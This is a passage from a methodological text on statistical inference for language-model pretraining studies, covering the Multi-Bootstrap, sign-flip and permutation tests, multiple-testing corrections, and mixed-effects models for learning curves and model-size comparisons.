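A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between samples by drawing many new samples from the data at hand. Each new sample is as large as the original, but because an item can come up more than once, some items appear several times and others not at all. From runs 1 to 5, one draw might be 3, 1, 3, 5, 2, which counts run 3 twice and leaves out run 4. The Multi-Bootstrap does this separately for the pretraining runs and the test examples:

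```
R = number of runs
N = number of test sentences

repeat 10,000 times:
    runs      = draw R runs, with replacement
    sentences = draw N test sentences, with replacement
    for each run in runs:
        score = accuracy of that run on sentences
    save the average of the R scores

interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the saved averages
```

In each repeat, every run gets the same sentences, because a sentence that is hard for one run tends to be hard for the others. If each run has several probes, the procedure averages over them. The procedure should still draw whole sentences when the labels are word-level.

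Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 repeats. Hesterberg's *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) recommends at least 10,000 when accuracy matters. More repeats make the calculation more precise, but they can't compensate for having too few runs.

The earlier example of ten runs tested on 1,000 sentences shows why the procedure draws both runs and sentences. The real standard deviation between runs was about 0.6 points. If average accuracy is 90%, the average over all runs and sentences has a true standard error of 0.63 points, which different bootstraps would estimate as follows.

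| What the bootstrap draws | Estimated standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| The 10,000 individual answers | 0.30 |
| Runs only | 0.30 |
| Sentences only | 0.60 |
| Runs and sentences | 0.71 |

Resampling individual answers treats the table as 10,000 independent observations, although it contains only ten runs and 1,000 sentences. If only runs are resampled, the uncertainty estimate applies only to these 1,000 sentences, and if only sentences are resampled, it applies only to these ten runs. In this example, most of the uncertainty comes from the sentences.

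Interpretability studies that use a bootstrap often resample only the inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend routine bootstrapping for circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour. They drew 100 new datasets and repeated the search on each, using one copy each of GPT-2 small and two Llama models. The circuits varied a lot between datasets, but the experiment does not measure how much they would vary between pretraining runs.

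The Multi-Bootstrap's estimate of 0.71 is somewhat too high because drawing runs and sentences separately exaggerates the *interaction*, which here means the tendency of particular runs to get particular sentences right. In a large table of runs and sentences, the method counts the variance from this source three times, and with ten runs 2.8 times. Statisticians knew about this problem before Sellam and colleagues named the method. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied the same resampling method for film ratings, with customers and films in place of runs and sentences, and cited a proof by McCullagh that no bootstrap can give exactly the right variance for such a table.

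An interval that is slightly too wide is usually acceptable. Owen's result also holds for unbalanced data, and *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends it to tables with more than two factors. A study could therefore resample runs, sentences and annotators separately, even if some combinations are missing.

### The theorem and its conditions

Sellam and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer when there are enough runs and examples. Let $\theta$ be the average score over all the models a recipe could produce and all possible test examples, $\hat\theta$ the observed average, and $\hat\theta^*$ the average in one bootstrap repeat. With $n_s$ runs and $n_x$ test examples, both errors approach the same normal distribution:

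$$\hat\theta-\theta\;\approx\;\hat\theta^*-\hat\theta\;\approx\;\mathcal N\!\left(0,\;\frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{n_s}+\frac{V_{\text{examples}}}{n_x}\right)$$

$V_{\text{runs}}$ is the variance between runs in their true average scores, and $V_{\text{examples}}$ is the variance between examples in their average scores over all possible runs. The formula omits the interaction term because it shrinks faster than the other two. The observed spread of the bootstrap averages therefore matches the unobservable spread of the error.

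The theorem has four main conditions:

- The runs are independent draws from the recipe. The faulty "weight-seed" runs among the PolyPythias fail this because they are close to reruns of one model.
- The test examples are independent draws from the population of interest.
- The score is an average over examples, with finite variance. Accuracy always qualifies.
- The numbers of runs and examples both grow, in a fixed proportion to each other.

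Probing studies have the most trouble meeting the last condition. A study with five runs and 50,000 test words has plenty of words, but the theorem gives no guarantee for only five runs. Sellam and colleagues also did not prove how quickly the approximation improves as the numbers of runs and words grow.

The theorem does not cover macro-F1 or correlations, because they are not averages over examples. Sellam and colleagues conjecture that the method also works for scores, such as AUC, that behave like averages in large samples. Their main example, a correlation over 60 occupations, depends on this conjecture. Codelength combines a part that encodes the data, which is a sum over examples, with a part that encodes the probe, which is a single number for each probe. Researchers can resample the examples for the first part but have to leave the second unchanged.

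### Fixed baseline, paired and unpaired designs

What a study should draw depends on how the two things it compares are related.

In a **fixed-baseline** comparison, only one side has several runs, and the other is a single number, such as chance accuracy or the score of one published model. The procedure computes an interval for the runs and checks where the baseline falls. Sellam and colleagues found that the MultiBERTs outperform the original BERT by 1.9 to 2.9 points (95% interval, p < 0.001) on the question-answering benchmark SQuAD 2.0.

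This is strong evidence that the average MultiBERT beats that one model. Sellam and colleagues also use it to support the claim that their training procedure beats the original one, but it is much weaker evidence for that. If the original were a 26th run of the same recipe, it would have a 1/26 chance (about 4%) of scoring lowest. Training more MultiBERTs would not show how much other runs of the original recipe would have varied.

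**Paired.** If both conditions come from the same pretraining runs, each repeat uses the same runs and examples for both and saves the difference. The gain in precision depends on how closely the two scores go together. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, gives the standard formula:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

If both scores have a standard deviation of 0.11 across runs and a correlation of 0.7, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.085. If the scores were uncorrelated, it would be 0.156, and the study would need more than three times as many runs for the same precision.

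Many probing comparisons have this form, including those between two layers of the same model, two checkpoints of the same run, or a trained model and its own step-0 checkpoint. It is therefore usually better to treat an untrained network as one side of a pair than as a fixed baseline.

The **unpaired** version applies when the two conditions have separate runs, as with two architectures. Each repeat draws runs separately for each condition but uses the same test examples for both. This assumes the two sets of runs are unrelated. If their scores are positively correlated, the interval will be too wide, which is safer than an interval that is too narrow.

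For a one-sided test of any difference, the p-value is the share of repeats in which the difference has the wrong sign.

### The gender-bias intervention

Sellam and colleagues applied the paired and unpaired designs to counterfactual data augmentation, a method for reducing gender bias. It swaps male and female pronouns in the training text, so that words like "doctor" no longer appear mostly with "he". They trained each of the 25 MultiBERTs for another 50,000 steps on the altered text and measured the bias correlation on Winogender before and after.

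Before the extra training, the runs ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, and afterwards from 0.0 to 0.4. Because the ranges overlap, comparing one model without the extra training to one with it from another seed could have shown an increase. In the paired test, the average fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). Accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.6% to 62.3% (p = 0.21).

With 1,000 repeats, a p-value of 0.001 means the difference had the wrong sign in about one of them. With unlimited repeats, the p-value could be as high as 0.005. This doesn't affect the conclusion, but it would matter if the study had tested dozens of outcomes.

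The test also can't identify the cause of the change. The treated models had 50,000 more training steps as well as different text, and no comparison group received the extra steps on ordinary text. Training for 2.5% longer seems unlikely to lower the correlation this much, but a second set of continued runs, on ordinary text, would have shown whether it did.

Sellam and colleagues then tested whether it helps to use the altered text from the start. They trained 25 new models on it for the full two million steps and compared them with the 25 continued ones. The new models were not continued from the old runs, so this comparison was unpaired.

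| What the bootstrap draws | Continued | From scratch | Difference | p | Implied standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs and occupations | 0.256 | 0.192 | −0.064 | 0.132 | 0.057 |
| Runs only | 0.264 | 0.194 | −0.070 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Occupations only | 0.259 | 0.193 | −0.067 | 0.053 | 0.041 |

The last column is the standard error that would give each p-value if the differences were normally distributed. The averages differ slightly between rows, apparently because each is taken over random repeats.

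A researcher who resampled only the runs would have reported a clear improvement, with a p-value of 0.005. That figure is reasonable for judging whether new runs would show the same difference *on these 60 occupations*, but 0.132 is the better figure for occupations in general. The higher p-value doesn't show that training from scratch makes no difference, since the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.18 to +0.05.

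The exaggerated interaction may have made the p-value of 0.132 somewhat too high. The standard errors for runs alone and occupations alone combine to 0.049, and even this counts the interaction twice. I would guess that the correct p-value is between 0.05 and 0.10, but I can't estimate it more precisely from the rounded figures. More runs would reduce the uncertainty only up to a point, because much of it comes from having just 60 occupations.

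### What goes wrong with five runs

Sellam and colleagues had 25 runs per condition. Many studies have five or ten, and the bootstrap is least reliable there.

Five runs allow only 126 distinct resamples, if their order doesn't matter. Resampling the test examples as well adds variety, but not to the part of the uncertainty that comes from the runs. The bootstrap also underestimates the between-run part of the variance by a factor of $(n-1)/n$, because it measures deviations from the average of the observed runs, which is always closer to them than the true average is. It also doesn't account for how poorly five runs estimate the variance.

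Hesterberg calculates the combined effect for normally distributed data. With five observations, a 95% interval misses the true value 7.7% of the time on each side instead of the intended 2.5%, so it is in effect an 85% interval. The table also includes the same calculation for 25 runs.

| Runs | Distinct resamples | Share of the between-run variance captured | Misses per side (should be 2.5%) | Smallest one-sided p in a sign-flip test |
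|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 126 | 80% | 7.7% | 0.031 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 90% | 4.8% | 0.001 |
| 25 | 63 trillion | 96% | 3.3% | 0.00000003 |

The sign-flip test in the last column is an exact alternative for paired data. If two layers encode a property equally well, the difference between them in any run is as likely to be positive as negative. The test computes the average difference for every combination of signs, and the one-sided p-value is the fraction of these averages that are at least as large as the observed one. Five runs have $2^5=32$ combinations, including the observed one, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/32.

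Suppose that the differences in F1 between two layers in five runs are +1.1, +0.9, +0.7, +0.5 and −0.2, an average of 0.6 points. Three tests of the same numbers give very different one-sided p-values:

- In the sign-flip test, only two of the 32 combinations have an average of at least 0.6, which gives p = 0.063.
- In a t-test, the average is 2.68 standard errors above zero, which gives p = 0.028.
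- In a bootstrap of the runs, the average is negative in 11 of the 3,125 equally likely ordered draws, which gives p = 0.004.

The bootstrap result is too optimistic. If the last difference were +0.2, every resample would have a positive average and the bootstrap p-value would be zero, however small the differences were. Yet even with no real difference between the layers, all five runs would favour a given layer 3% of the time. Sellam and colleagues report p < 0.001 from five paired runs in a comparison of one million and two million training steps. Five runs can't support a p-value that small without further assumptions about how the differences are distributed.

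Du's experiments show the same conflict. Du trained a small news classifier with and without two common training tricks, using the same three seeds for both versions. The tricks raised accuracy by an average of 1.03 points. A bootstrap interval ran from 0.76 to 1.20, and an unpaired t-test gave p = 0.003, but a two-sided sign-flip test gave p = 0.24.

Du proposes claiming an improvement only if both the interval and the sign-flip test support it, and presents the lack of significant results at three seeds as useful caution. But with three runs, the smallest p-value the two-sided sign-flip test can give is 2/8, or 0.25 (Du's 0.24 comes from drawing the signs at random), so even an improvement of 50 points would have failed. Du's check for false positives is equally uninformative, because it compares identical models trained from identical seeds, so their difference is zero by construction.

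Hesterberg suggests drawing $n-1$ observations instead of $n$ to restore the missing variance, so a study with five runs would draw four in each repeat of the Multi-Bootstrap. The study can then use the standard deviation of the saved averages as the standard error and compute a confidence interval with the t-distribution value, 2.78 for five runs, instead of the usual 1.96. This interval will be wider than necessary if most of the uncertainty comes from the test examples.

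### Choosing another test

With few runs and a large test set, I would use a t-test on one number per run: the difference between the two conditions in a paired design, or the run's average score in an unpaired one. Welch's version allows the two groups to have different variances. Hesterberg finds that for strongly skewed data the ordinary t interval is more accurate than the usual bootstrap interval up to a sample size of 34, so the t-test is a good default for every public suite. However, it treats the test set as fixed, so on Winogender it would have had the same limitation as resampling only the runs.

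Permutation tests do not assume normality. The sign-flip test suits paired runs if their differences would be symmetric around zero when there is no effect. For unpaired runs, the equivalent test pools all the scores and reassigns them to the two groups in every possible way. Five runs per group give 252 assignments and a minimum one-sided p-value of 0.004, while three per group give only 20 assignments and a minimum of 0.05.

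Researchers in other fields face the same limits when they have few independent units. A permutation test never rejects the null hypothesis if its significance level is below one divided by the number of rearrangements, as *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019) points out. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018) describes a sign-based test that needs at least five treated and five untreated groups to reach significance at 0.05.

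A permutation test reassigns scores between groups, which only makes sense if the groups would have the same variance without an effect. Among the PolyPythias, the 410M models vary more than the smaller ones, so Welch's test is safer for comparisons that include them. Permutation tests also don't directly give an interval for the size of a difference, which is usually more useful than a p-value for a probing result.

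A computer can try every combination of signs for up to about 20 paired runs, but with more it has to draw them at random. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses about 10,000 random draws and adds one to both the count of extreme results and the number of draws, so that the p-value cannot be zero. When few distinct rearrangements exist, the paper relies mainly on a minimum effect size fixed in advance and treats the test as supporting evidence. A probing study with five runs could do the same, for example by deciding beforehand that differences below one F1 point don't matter.

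Mixed-effects models are the most flexible option. They describe each answer or score as a sum of fixed effects, which the study wants to estimate, and random effects, which vary between runs or test items. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, use them to compare language systems whose variants were all tested on the same sentences. In their basic model, the score for a sentence is

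$$Y=\beta+\beta_c\,\mathbb I_c+b_s+\epsilon$$

where $\beta$ is the baseline's average, $\mathbb I_c$ is 1 for the new system and 0 for the baseline, $\beta_c$ is the difference between them, $b_s$ is the deviation of sentence $s$, and $\epsilon$ is the remaining error. They fit the model with and without $\beta_c$ and compare how well the two versions explain the data.

The statistical model for a pretraining study has to include a deviation for each run. Otherwise, a run's 1,000 answers count as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about the recipe, which is the mistake in the first row of the sentence-bootstrap table. In a paired study, the model also has to let the effect differ between runs. *DECoVaC* (2019) likewise includes the random seed as a factor when testing whether one architecture outperforms another.

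With these models, researchers can answer more detailed questions. Hagmann and colleagues add properties of the test data, such as how rare a sentence's words are, and test whether the difference between systems depends on them. A probing study could test in the same way whether the gap between two layers is larger for rare words than for common ones. The models also handle missing data and several sources of variation at once.

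Mixed-effects models assume normally distributed effects, and right-or-wrong answers need a logistic version. With five runs, they estimate between-run variance as poorly as any other method, and the standard comparison of the two fits gives p-values that are too low unless the software applies a small-sample correction. With ten or more runs, I would choose a mixed-effects model for a question about particular kinds of examples, and the Multi-Bootstrap for a simple question about the average on a small test set.

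### Testing many layers and tasks

A study that compares two conditions in 12 layers on seven tasks runs 84 tests. If there were no real differences, about four would still have p-values below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.0006. Holm's method is never less powerful and limits the chance of any false positive to the same level. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose that seven tasks have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.009, 0.02, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6. Five are below 0.05, but only two pass Bonferroni and three pass Holm.

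*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) recommends Holm's method for identifying the datasets on which one system is better than another. To count those datasets, it recommends a procedure based on Fisher's method if the datasets are independent and one based on Bonferroni if they are not. Probing tasks tested on the same pretraining runs are not independent, because an unusual run can affect all of them, so the Bonferroni procedure is the right one for counting.

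With few runs, an exact test may be unable to reach these corrected thresholds. Ten runs can't give a one-sided sign-flip p-value below 1/1,024, or about 0.00098, so none of the 84 tests could pass at 0.0006, however large the differences. With five runs, no test could pass even if the correction covered only two tests.

A better method is to test all the layers and tasks together:

1. For each run, calculate the difference between the conditions for every layer and task.
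2. Choose a combination of signs for the runs, and flip *all* the differences of a run together.
3. Divide each average difference by its standard error, and record the largest of the 84 results.
4. Repeat this for every combination of signs.
5. Count a layer and task as significant if at most 5% of the recorded values are as large as its own original result.

Flipping a whole run at once preserves the correlations between layers. Neighbouring layers often have nearly the same scores, so 12 layers may amount to only three or four separate tests, and the correction adjusts for this. The lowest possible p-value is 1/1,024 for ten runs and 1/32 for five, no matter how many layers and tasks the study includes. But the method is fragile with so few runs as five, because a layer whose five differences are almost identical has a tiny standard error and can dominate the maximum.

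Picking the layer with the largest difference and then testing it on the same data is also a form of multiple testing, even if the paper reports only one p-value, and it will exaggerate the effect. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the layer in advance, or by choosing it using some of the runs and testing it on the rest. Fixing it in advance is usually better, because splitting ten runs leaves perhaps five for the test.

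## Testing claims about training time and model size

Studies of learning curves tend to claim that a property appears at about a certain step, that one property appears before another, or that larger models encode more. The usual tests work for all three if the study first reduces each run to one number and then compares runs.

| Claim | Number from each run | Question for the test |
|---|---|---|
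| The property appears around step X | log of the onset step | What interval do the runs give? |
| Property A appears before property B | difference between the two log onsets | Is the average difference above zero? |
| Larger models encode more | final probe score | Do runs of the larger size score higher? |

Treating checkpoints as independent samples can make a result look far too certain. Suppose five runs have average scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each run's late checkpoints vary around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With 100 checkpoints per run, the overall average has a standard error of 0.45 points, but treating the 500 scores as independent gives 0.05.

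*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* compares artificial pretraining tasks using one run per configuration. It reports standard deviations across checkpoints, which don't measure variation between seeds. When the paper added two seeds to its most important configuration, the artificial language improved verbatim retrieval in two of the three seeds and made it slightly worse in the third.

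### The step at which a property appears

The onset step is the first step where a run's probe score passes a fixed threshold. Noise tends to make it too early, because a fluctuating score may cross the threshold briefly before it crosses for good. A run with more checkpoints has more chances to cross early, so onsets from densely and sparsely saved runs are not directly comparable.

Chang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each token's surprisal, with training steps on a log scale. They defined the onset of learning as the point where the curve first gets halfway from chance to its lowest value. They steadily increased the gap between checkpoints, from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end, so that they would not miss early changes.

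A halfway threshold suits tasks with different score ranges, but it assigns an onset even to a run in which the model barely learned the property. A study that uses this threshold should also require a minimum final score.

Here is an invented example with five runs, two properties and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

| Run | Onset of A | Onset of B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1.50 |
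| 2 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 1.50 |

Averaging the logs of the onset steps for property A and converting back gives an average onset for the recipe of about step 3,400, with a 95% interval from 2,000 to 5,600. The interval for a single new run is much wider, from about 1,000 to 11,600, so "A appears around step 3,000" is a fair summary of these five runs but would not reliably predict the onset in a sixth.

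*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) estimates onsets run by run in this way. Induction heads are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The study estimates each run's onset by fitting straight segments to its curve. It trained three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and context length and found narrow 95% intervals. Its formula for predicting the onset also worked for all three seeds when refitted to each one separately.

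Some runs may have no onset. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how a small model's responses to different tokens develop during training. A group of tokens broke away from the main body of the map in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4. Leaving out such runs would make the recipe look faster and more reliable than it is. A better report gives the number of runs that reached the threshold and the median onset, counting runs that never reached it as later than the last checkpoint.

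### Which property comes first

In the invented table, the onsets of A and B overlap, and an unpaired t-test shows no clear difference (p = 0.19). But B comes later than A in every run. The average ratio of B's onset to A's is 1.44, with a 95% interval from 1.25 to 1.66, and an exact sign-flip test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with five runs. Pairing the onsets by run makes the difference easier to detect because a run that is slow to learn A is also slow to learn B.

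The spacing between checkpoints limits how precise the ratios can be. In run 4, A passed its threshold between steps 3,000 and 4,000, and B between 4,000 and 5,000. A came first, but the gap could be anything from almost nothing to 2,000 steps.

The order can also depend on the threshold. Suppose A gets halfway to its final score at step 2,000 but takes until step 20,000 to get 90% of the way, while B reaches the same points at steps 4,000 and 8,000. A comes first if the threshold is 50%, but B does if it is 90%. Researchers who make a claim about order should show that it holds at several thresholds or state which part of the rise they mean.

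Claims based on large gaps in training time are much safer. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports the same order in all its training runs: models distinguish transitive from intransitive verbs before step 100, finer classes of verbs after step 100, and relative clauses after step 1,000. Only a very large seed effect would reverse the first and last of these. A smaller one might reverse the gap between steps 5,000 and 6,000 that Reblitz-Richardson found in one OLMo-2 run.

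### How averaging hides a jump

An averaged learning curve can have a shape that no run has. Imagine five runs whose probe scores jump from 20 to 80 in a single step, but at different times:

| Step | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that have jumped | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Average score | 20 | 32 | 44 | 56 | 68 | 80 |

The average across runs rises steadily for thousands of steps, passing through 32, 44, 56 and 68, although no individual run ever has any of these scores. The average's onset is step 1,000 with a threshold of 30, step 3,000 with 50, and step 5,000 with 70, whereas each individual run has the same onset at all three thresholds.

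A study can recover the true shape by shifting each curve so that its onset is at zero and then averaging the curves. Plotting each run as a thin line is even simpler, and the plot is still readable with ten runs.

Averaging a score over test examples can also hide sudden changes within a single run. Chang and colleagues found that the loss on the whole corpus fell smoothly while the loss on individual tokens rose and fell suddenly. A smooth probe curve from a single run therefore does not prove that the model learned the property gradually.

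### One million steps or two

Sellam and colleagues tested whether BERT improves if pretraining continues from one million to two million steps. They had models at both points for five of the MultiBERTs, fine-tuned each model five times per task, and used the paired Multi-Bootstrap to compare the results. Among these tasks, MNLI and RTE test whether one sentence follows from another, and MRPC tests whether two sentences mean the same thing.

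| Task | Test examples | Accuracy at 1M steps | Accuracy at 2M steps | Difference (points) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9,815 | 83.7% | 84.4% | +0.7 | < 0.001 |
| RTE | 277 | 64.4% | 65.5% | +1.1 | 0.141 |
| MRPC | 408 | 86.1% | 86.0% | −0.1 | 0.564 |

The largest gain, 1.1 points on RTE, is not significant. RTE has only 277 test examples, so this gain is about three examples, while the 0.7-point gain on MNLI is about 69. The RTE result is compatible both with no gain and with a larger gain than on MNLI, so it does not show that longer training helps only on MNLI.

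Five runs alone are too few to support such a small p-value for MNLI. A t-test on the five differences would give 0.001 only if their standard deviation were at most 0.22 points. It could be that low, because each score already averages five fine-tuning runs, but the published averages don't show whether it was. The gain is probably small and consistent.

The cause of the gain is less clear. The one-million-step models appear to be checkpoints from the two-million-step runs. BERT's learning rate falls steadily to zero over the planned training time, so it would still have been at half its peak at these checkpoints. In that case, the comparison shows that the second half of a long run helps, but a run planned for one million steps might do better than these checkpoints. Sellam and colleagues also chose the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each training length, which is fair but means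 that the two sets of scores differ in more than pretraining time.

A probing study could use the same five runs without any fine-tuning. Each run has a checkpoint every 100,000 steps, so the study could fit a line through each run's probing scores from one to two million steps and test whether the mean of the five slopes is above zero. This uses 11 checkpoints per run but counts only five independent observations.

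### Whether larger models encode more

In this invented example, a study trains five runs at each of two model sizes and probes them on 5,000 test sentences. The run numbers are only labels, so the two runs in the same row have only their number in common.

| Run | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1% | 81.3% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 79.0% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 80.9% |
| 4 | 81.0% | 79.6% |
| 5 | 79.8% | 80.2% |
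| Average | 79.7% | 80.2% |

Someone with only the first run of each size would find the larger model 3.2 points better. Even an interval based on the test sentences would run from about 1.6 to 4.8 points and exclude zero. But the full set of runs gives a difference of 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to +2.0 (Welch's t-test, p = 0.47). The smaller model scores higher in ten of the 25 possible pairings of one small run with one large run.

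The full set shows that any difference due to model size is probably below 2 points, but a smaller difference is still possible. With this much variation between runs, detecting a true difference of half a point would take about 68 runs of each size.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) found a very similar pattern when varying the size of the fine-tuning set instead of the model. With seed 42, going from 2,000 to 2,600 training examples cut the error from 0.049 to 0.035, or 14 test items in 1,000. The interval over test items excluded zero for part of this improvement. With three new seeds, the error changed by −0.001, +0.005 and −0.001, and the average error was almost the same at all four set sizes.

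*ReScraper* (2026) reports a difference that does hold up. It compares two ways of preparing web text by pretraining a 400M-parameter model five times on each corpus. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations just under 0.004, and the worst run on the better corpus scored higher than the best run on the other. Welch's test gave p < 0.001. The difference is more than three standard deviations, which is large enough to detect with five runs per group.

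A study with more than two model sizes can fit a line to scores against the log of the parameter count. For the PolyPythias, each line would use the five runs that share a seed number, one per size. Seeds 1 to 9 then give nine slopes, in points per doubling of model size. The study can compare the average slope with zero using a t-test or sign-flip test, once with the 410M outliers and once without.

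Runs with the same seed number seem to share a shuffled dataset, and grouping them avoids counting that shared influence as independent evidence. Their initial weights, however, are not meaningfully related across model sizes, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

Two problems remain no matter how many seeds are used. The first is that Pythia-410M gives a probe 1,024 inputs per layer, while Pythia-14M gives it 128, so the probe might score higher on the larger model even without training. Measuring each run's gain over its own step-0 checkpoint partly corrects for this. The second is that depth and learning rate also change across the series. For instance, van der Wal and colleagues found lower codelength ratios on some tasks above 100M parameters, but the number of layers doubles at the same point, so depth could be the cause even if all nine slopes agreed.

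### When runs fall into two groups

A difference in average score can mean that every run improved or that more runs succeeded. Suppose a probe scores 90 if a run has learned a property and 10 if it hasn't. If three of ten small models and seven of ten large ones have learned it, the averages are 34 and 66. The successful runs score 90 at both sizes, so the larger models don't encode the property better. They may learn it more often, but this is uncertain because Fisher's exact test for three in ten against seven in ten gives p = 0.18. A split of two in ten against eight in ten would bring p below 0.05.

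Zhao and colleagues found this pattern when they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds at each size. The most common accuracy jumped suddenly at a certain size, but the average accuracy, the share of runs above 20% and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually. The exception was an abrupt change between two and three layers, when successful runs first appeared. Most runs still failed at that point, so a study with one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum size needed for the task.

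Chance alone can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose the probability of success rises evenly over five model sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and researchers train one model of each size. They have a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, which could come at any size after the first, and a 41% chance of seeing a larger model fail where a smaller one succeeded.

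Average accuracy can fall while successful runs keep getting better. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the models got wider. Among runs with at least 50% accuracy, the average rose throughout, and only the share of such runs dipped.

In a third task, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Most three-layer models were around 70% accurate on sentences that distinguish the two rules. Six-layer models were more accurate on average. Most of their 80 seeds reached 100%, but some scored 0%.

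The two groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, which can exaggerate such splits because a small change in the model may turn many wrong answers into right ones. For question formation and for the multiple-choice experiment with Qwen models, they confirmed this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from having a single peak. The ordinary training loss had a single peak, so checking it would not have revealed the groups.

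These experiments used artificial tasks or partly reset models, and none measured probe scores. The narrow bands around the PolyPythias' probe curves suggest that scores for standard linguistic properties rarely split in this way. Splits seem more likely for properties that a model can get right by following either of two competing rules. Ten runs are too few for a useful dip test, but a plot with one dot per run will usually show two well-separated groups if they exist.

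### Size and individual examples

A larger model can have better average accuracy than a smaller one and still do worse on some examples. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* with five sizes of BERT. They pretrained each size with ten seeds and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times.

One BERT-large model did worse than one BERT-base model on 4.5% of MNLI examples and better on 7%. These figures mean little, because two BERT-base models fine-tuned with different seeds also gave different answers on about 8% of examples, though their overall accuracy differed by only 0.1 points.

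Their solution was to calculate, for each example, the share of runs that got it right at each size. Some examples will still favour the smaller model by luck, and a mixed comparison estimates how many:

1. Put five small and five large models in group A, and the other five of each in group B.
2. Calculate the same differences between A and B. Both groups have the same mix of sizes, so any difference is luck.
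3. Choose a cut-off, such as a difference of 40 percentage points, and count how many examples exceed it in the real comparison and in the mixed one.
4. Subtract the second share from the first. Zhong and colleagues prove that the expected result is a lower bound on the true share of examples where larger models do worse.

The researchers compared BERT-large with BERT-mini, which has only four layers. BERT-large was worse by at least 40 points on 4.22% of examples, compared with 0.35% in the mixed comparison. The difference implies that BERT-large is worse on at least about 4% of examples, although its overall accuracy is 10 points higher. Wrong labels explain part of this. In a sample of the examples where BERT-mini did much better, they judged 66% of the labels clearly correct, compared with 86% for other examples.

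The estimate also shows why the pretraining run has to be the unit of analysis. Zhong and colleagues got a lower bound of 6% when they treated all 50 fine-tuned models of each size as independent. The bound fell to 4% when they combined the five fine-tuned versions of each pretrained model, which left ten pretraining runs per size.

A probing study could apply the method to the PolyPythias, using probes in place of the fine-tuned models. This could show whether larger models only add to what smaller ones encode or also lose some distinctions, for example on rare words.

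### A mixed-effects model for learning curves

A mixed-effects model can test time and size together without treating checkpoints as independent runs. For a stretch of training where scores rise roughly in line with the log of the step, the score of run $r$ at step $t$ is

$$y_{rt}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log t+\beta_2\log N_r+\beta_3\,\log t\,\log N_r+u_r+v_r\log t+\epsilon_{rt}$$

where $N_r$ is the run's number of parameters. The coefficient $\beta_3$ shows whether larger models improve faster. The random effects $u_r$ and $v_r$ let each run have its own level and its own rate of improvement, and $\epsilon_{rt}$ is the remaining error. In the notation of R's lme4 package, this is:

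```
score ~ log_step * log_size + (1 + log_step | run)
```

The term $v_r$ is easy to forget, but without it the model treats every checkpoint as independent evidence about the rate of improvement. Each run also needs its own label, such as "160M-seed3". If the label is "3", the software will treat seed-3 runs of different sizes as the same run. Errors at neighbouring checkpoints tend to be correlated, so the model should account for this or use fewer checkpoints.

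Over the whole of training, a probe curve is closer to an S-shape than to a line. An alternative is to give each run an S-curve with its own midpoint $m_r$ on the log scale, and to let the midpoint depend on size:

$$m_r=\mu+\gamma\log N_r+u_r$$

A negative $\gamma$ means that larger models learn the property earlier. Estimating a separate curve for each run preserves sharp rises that an average curve would blur. This approach fails for runs that never learn the property, because their curves have no midpoint.

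If every run has the same checkpoints, fitting a slope to each run and comparing the slopes gives nearly the same answer as the linear mixed model and is much easier to check. The mixed model is more useful when checkpoints are missing or the runs have different numbers of them.

### Sizes with only one run

Many claims about model size depend on a large model trained with only one seed, but results still vary between seeds at that scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3B-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds and found large differences on most benchmarks, even when the data order was the same and only the initial weights changed.

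When a study has only one training run, its checkpoints can help estimate how much results would vary between runs. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty 1B-parameter models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a run also varied more between runs, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. The researchers therefore use the fluctuation late in a single run to measure noise without training more models.

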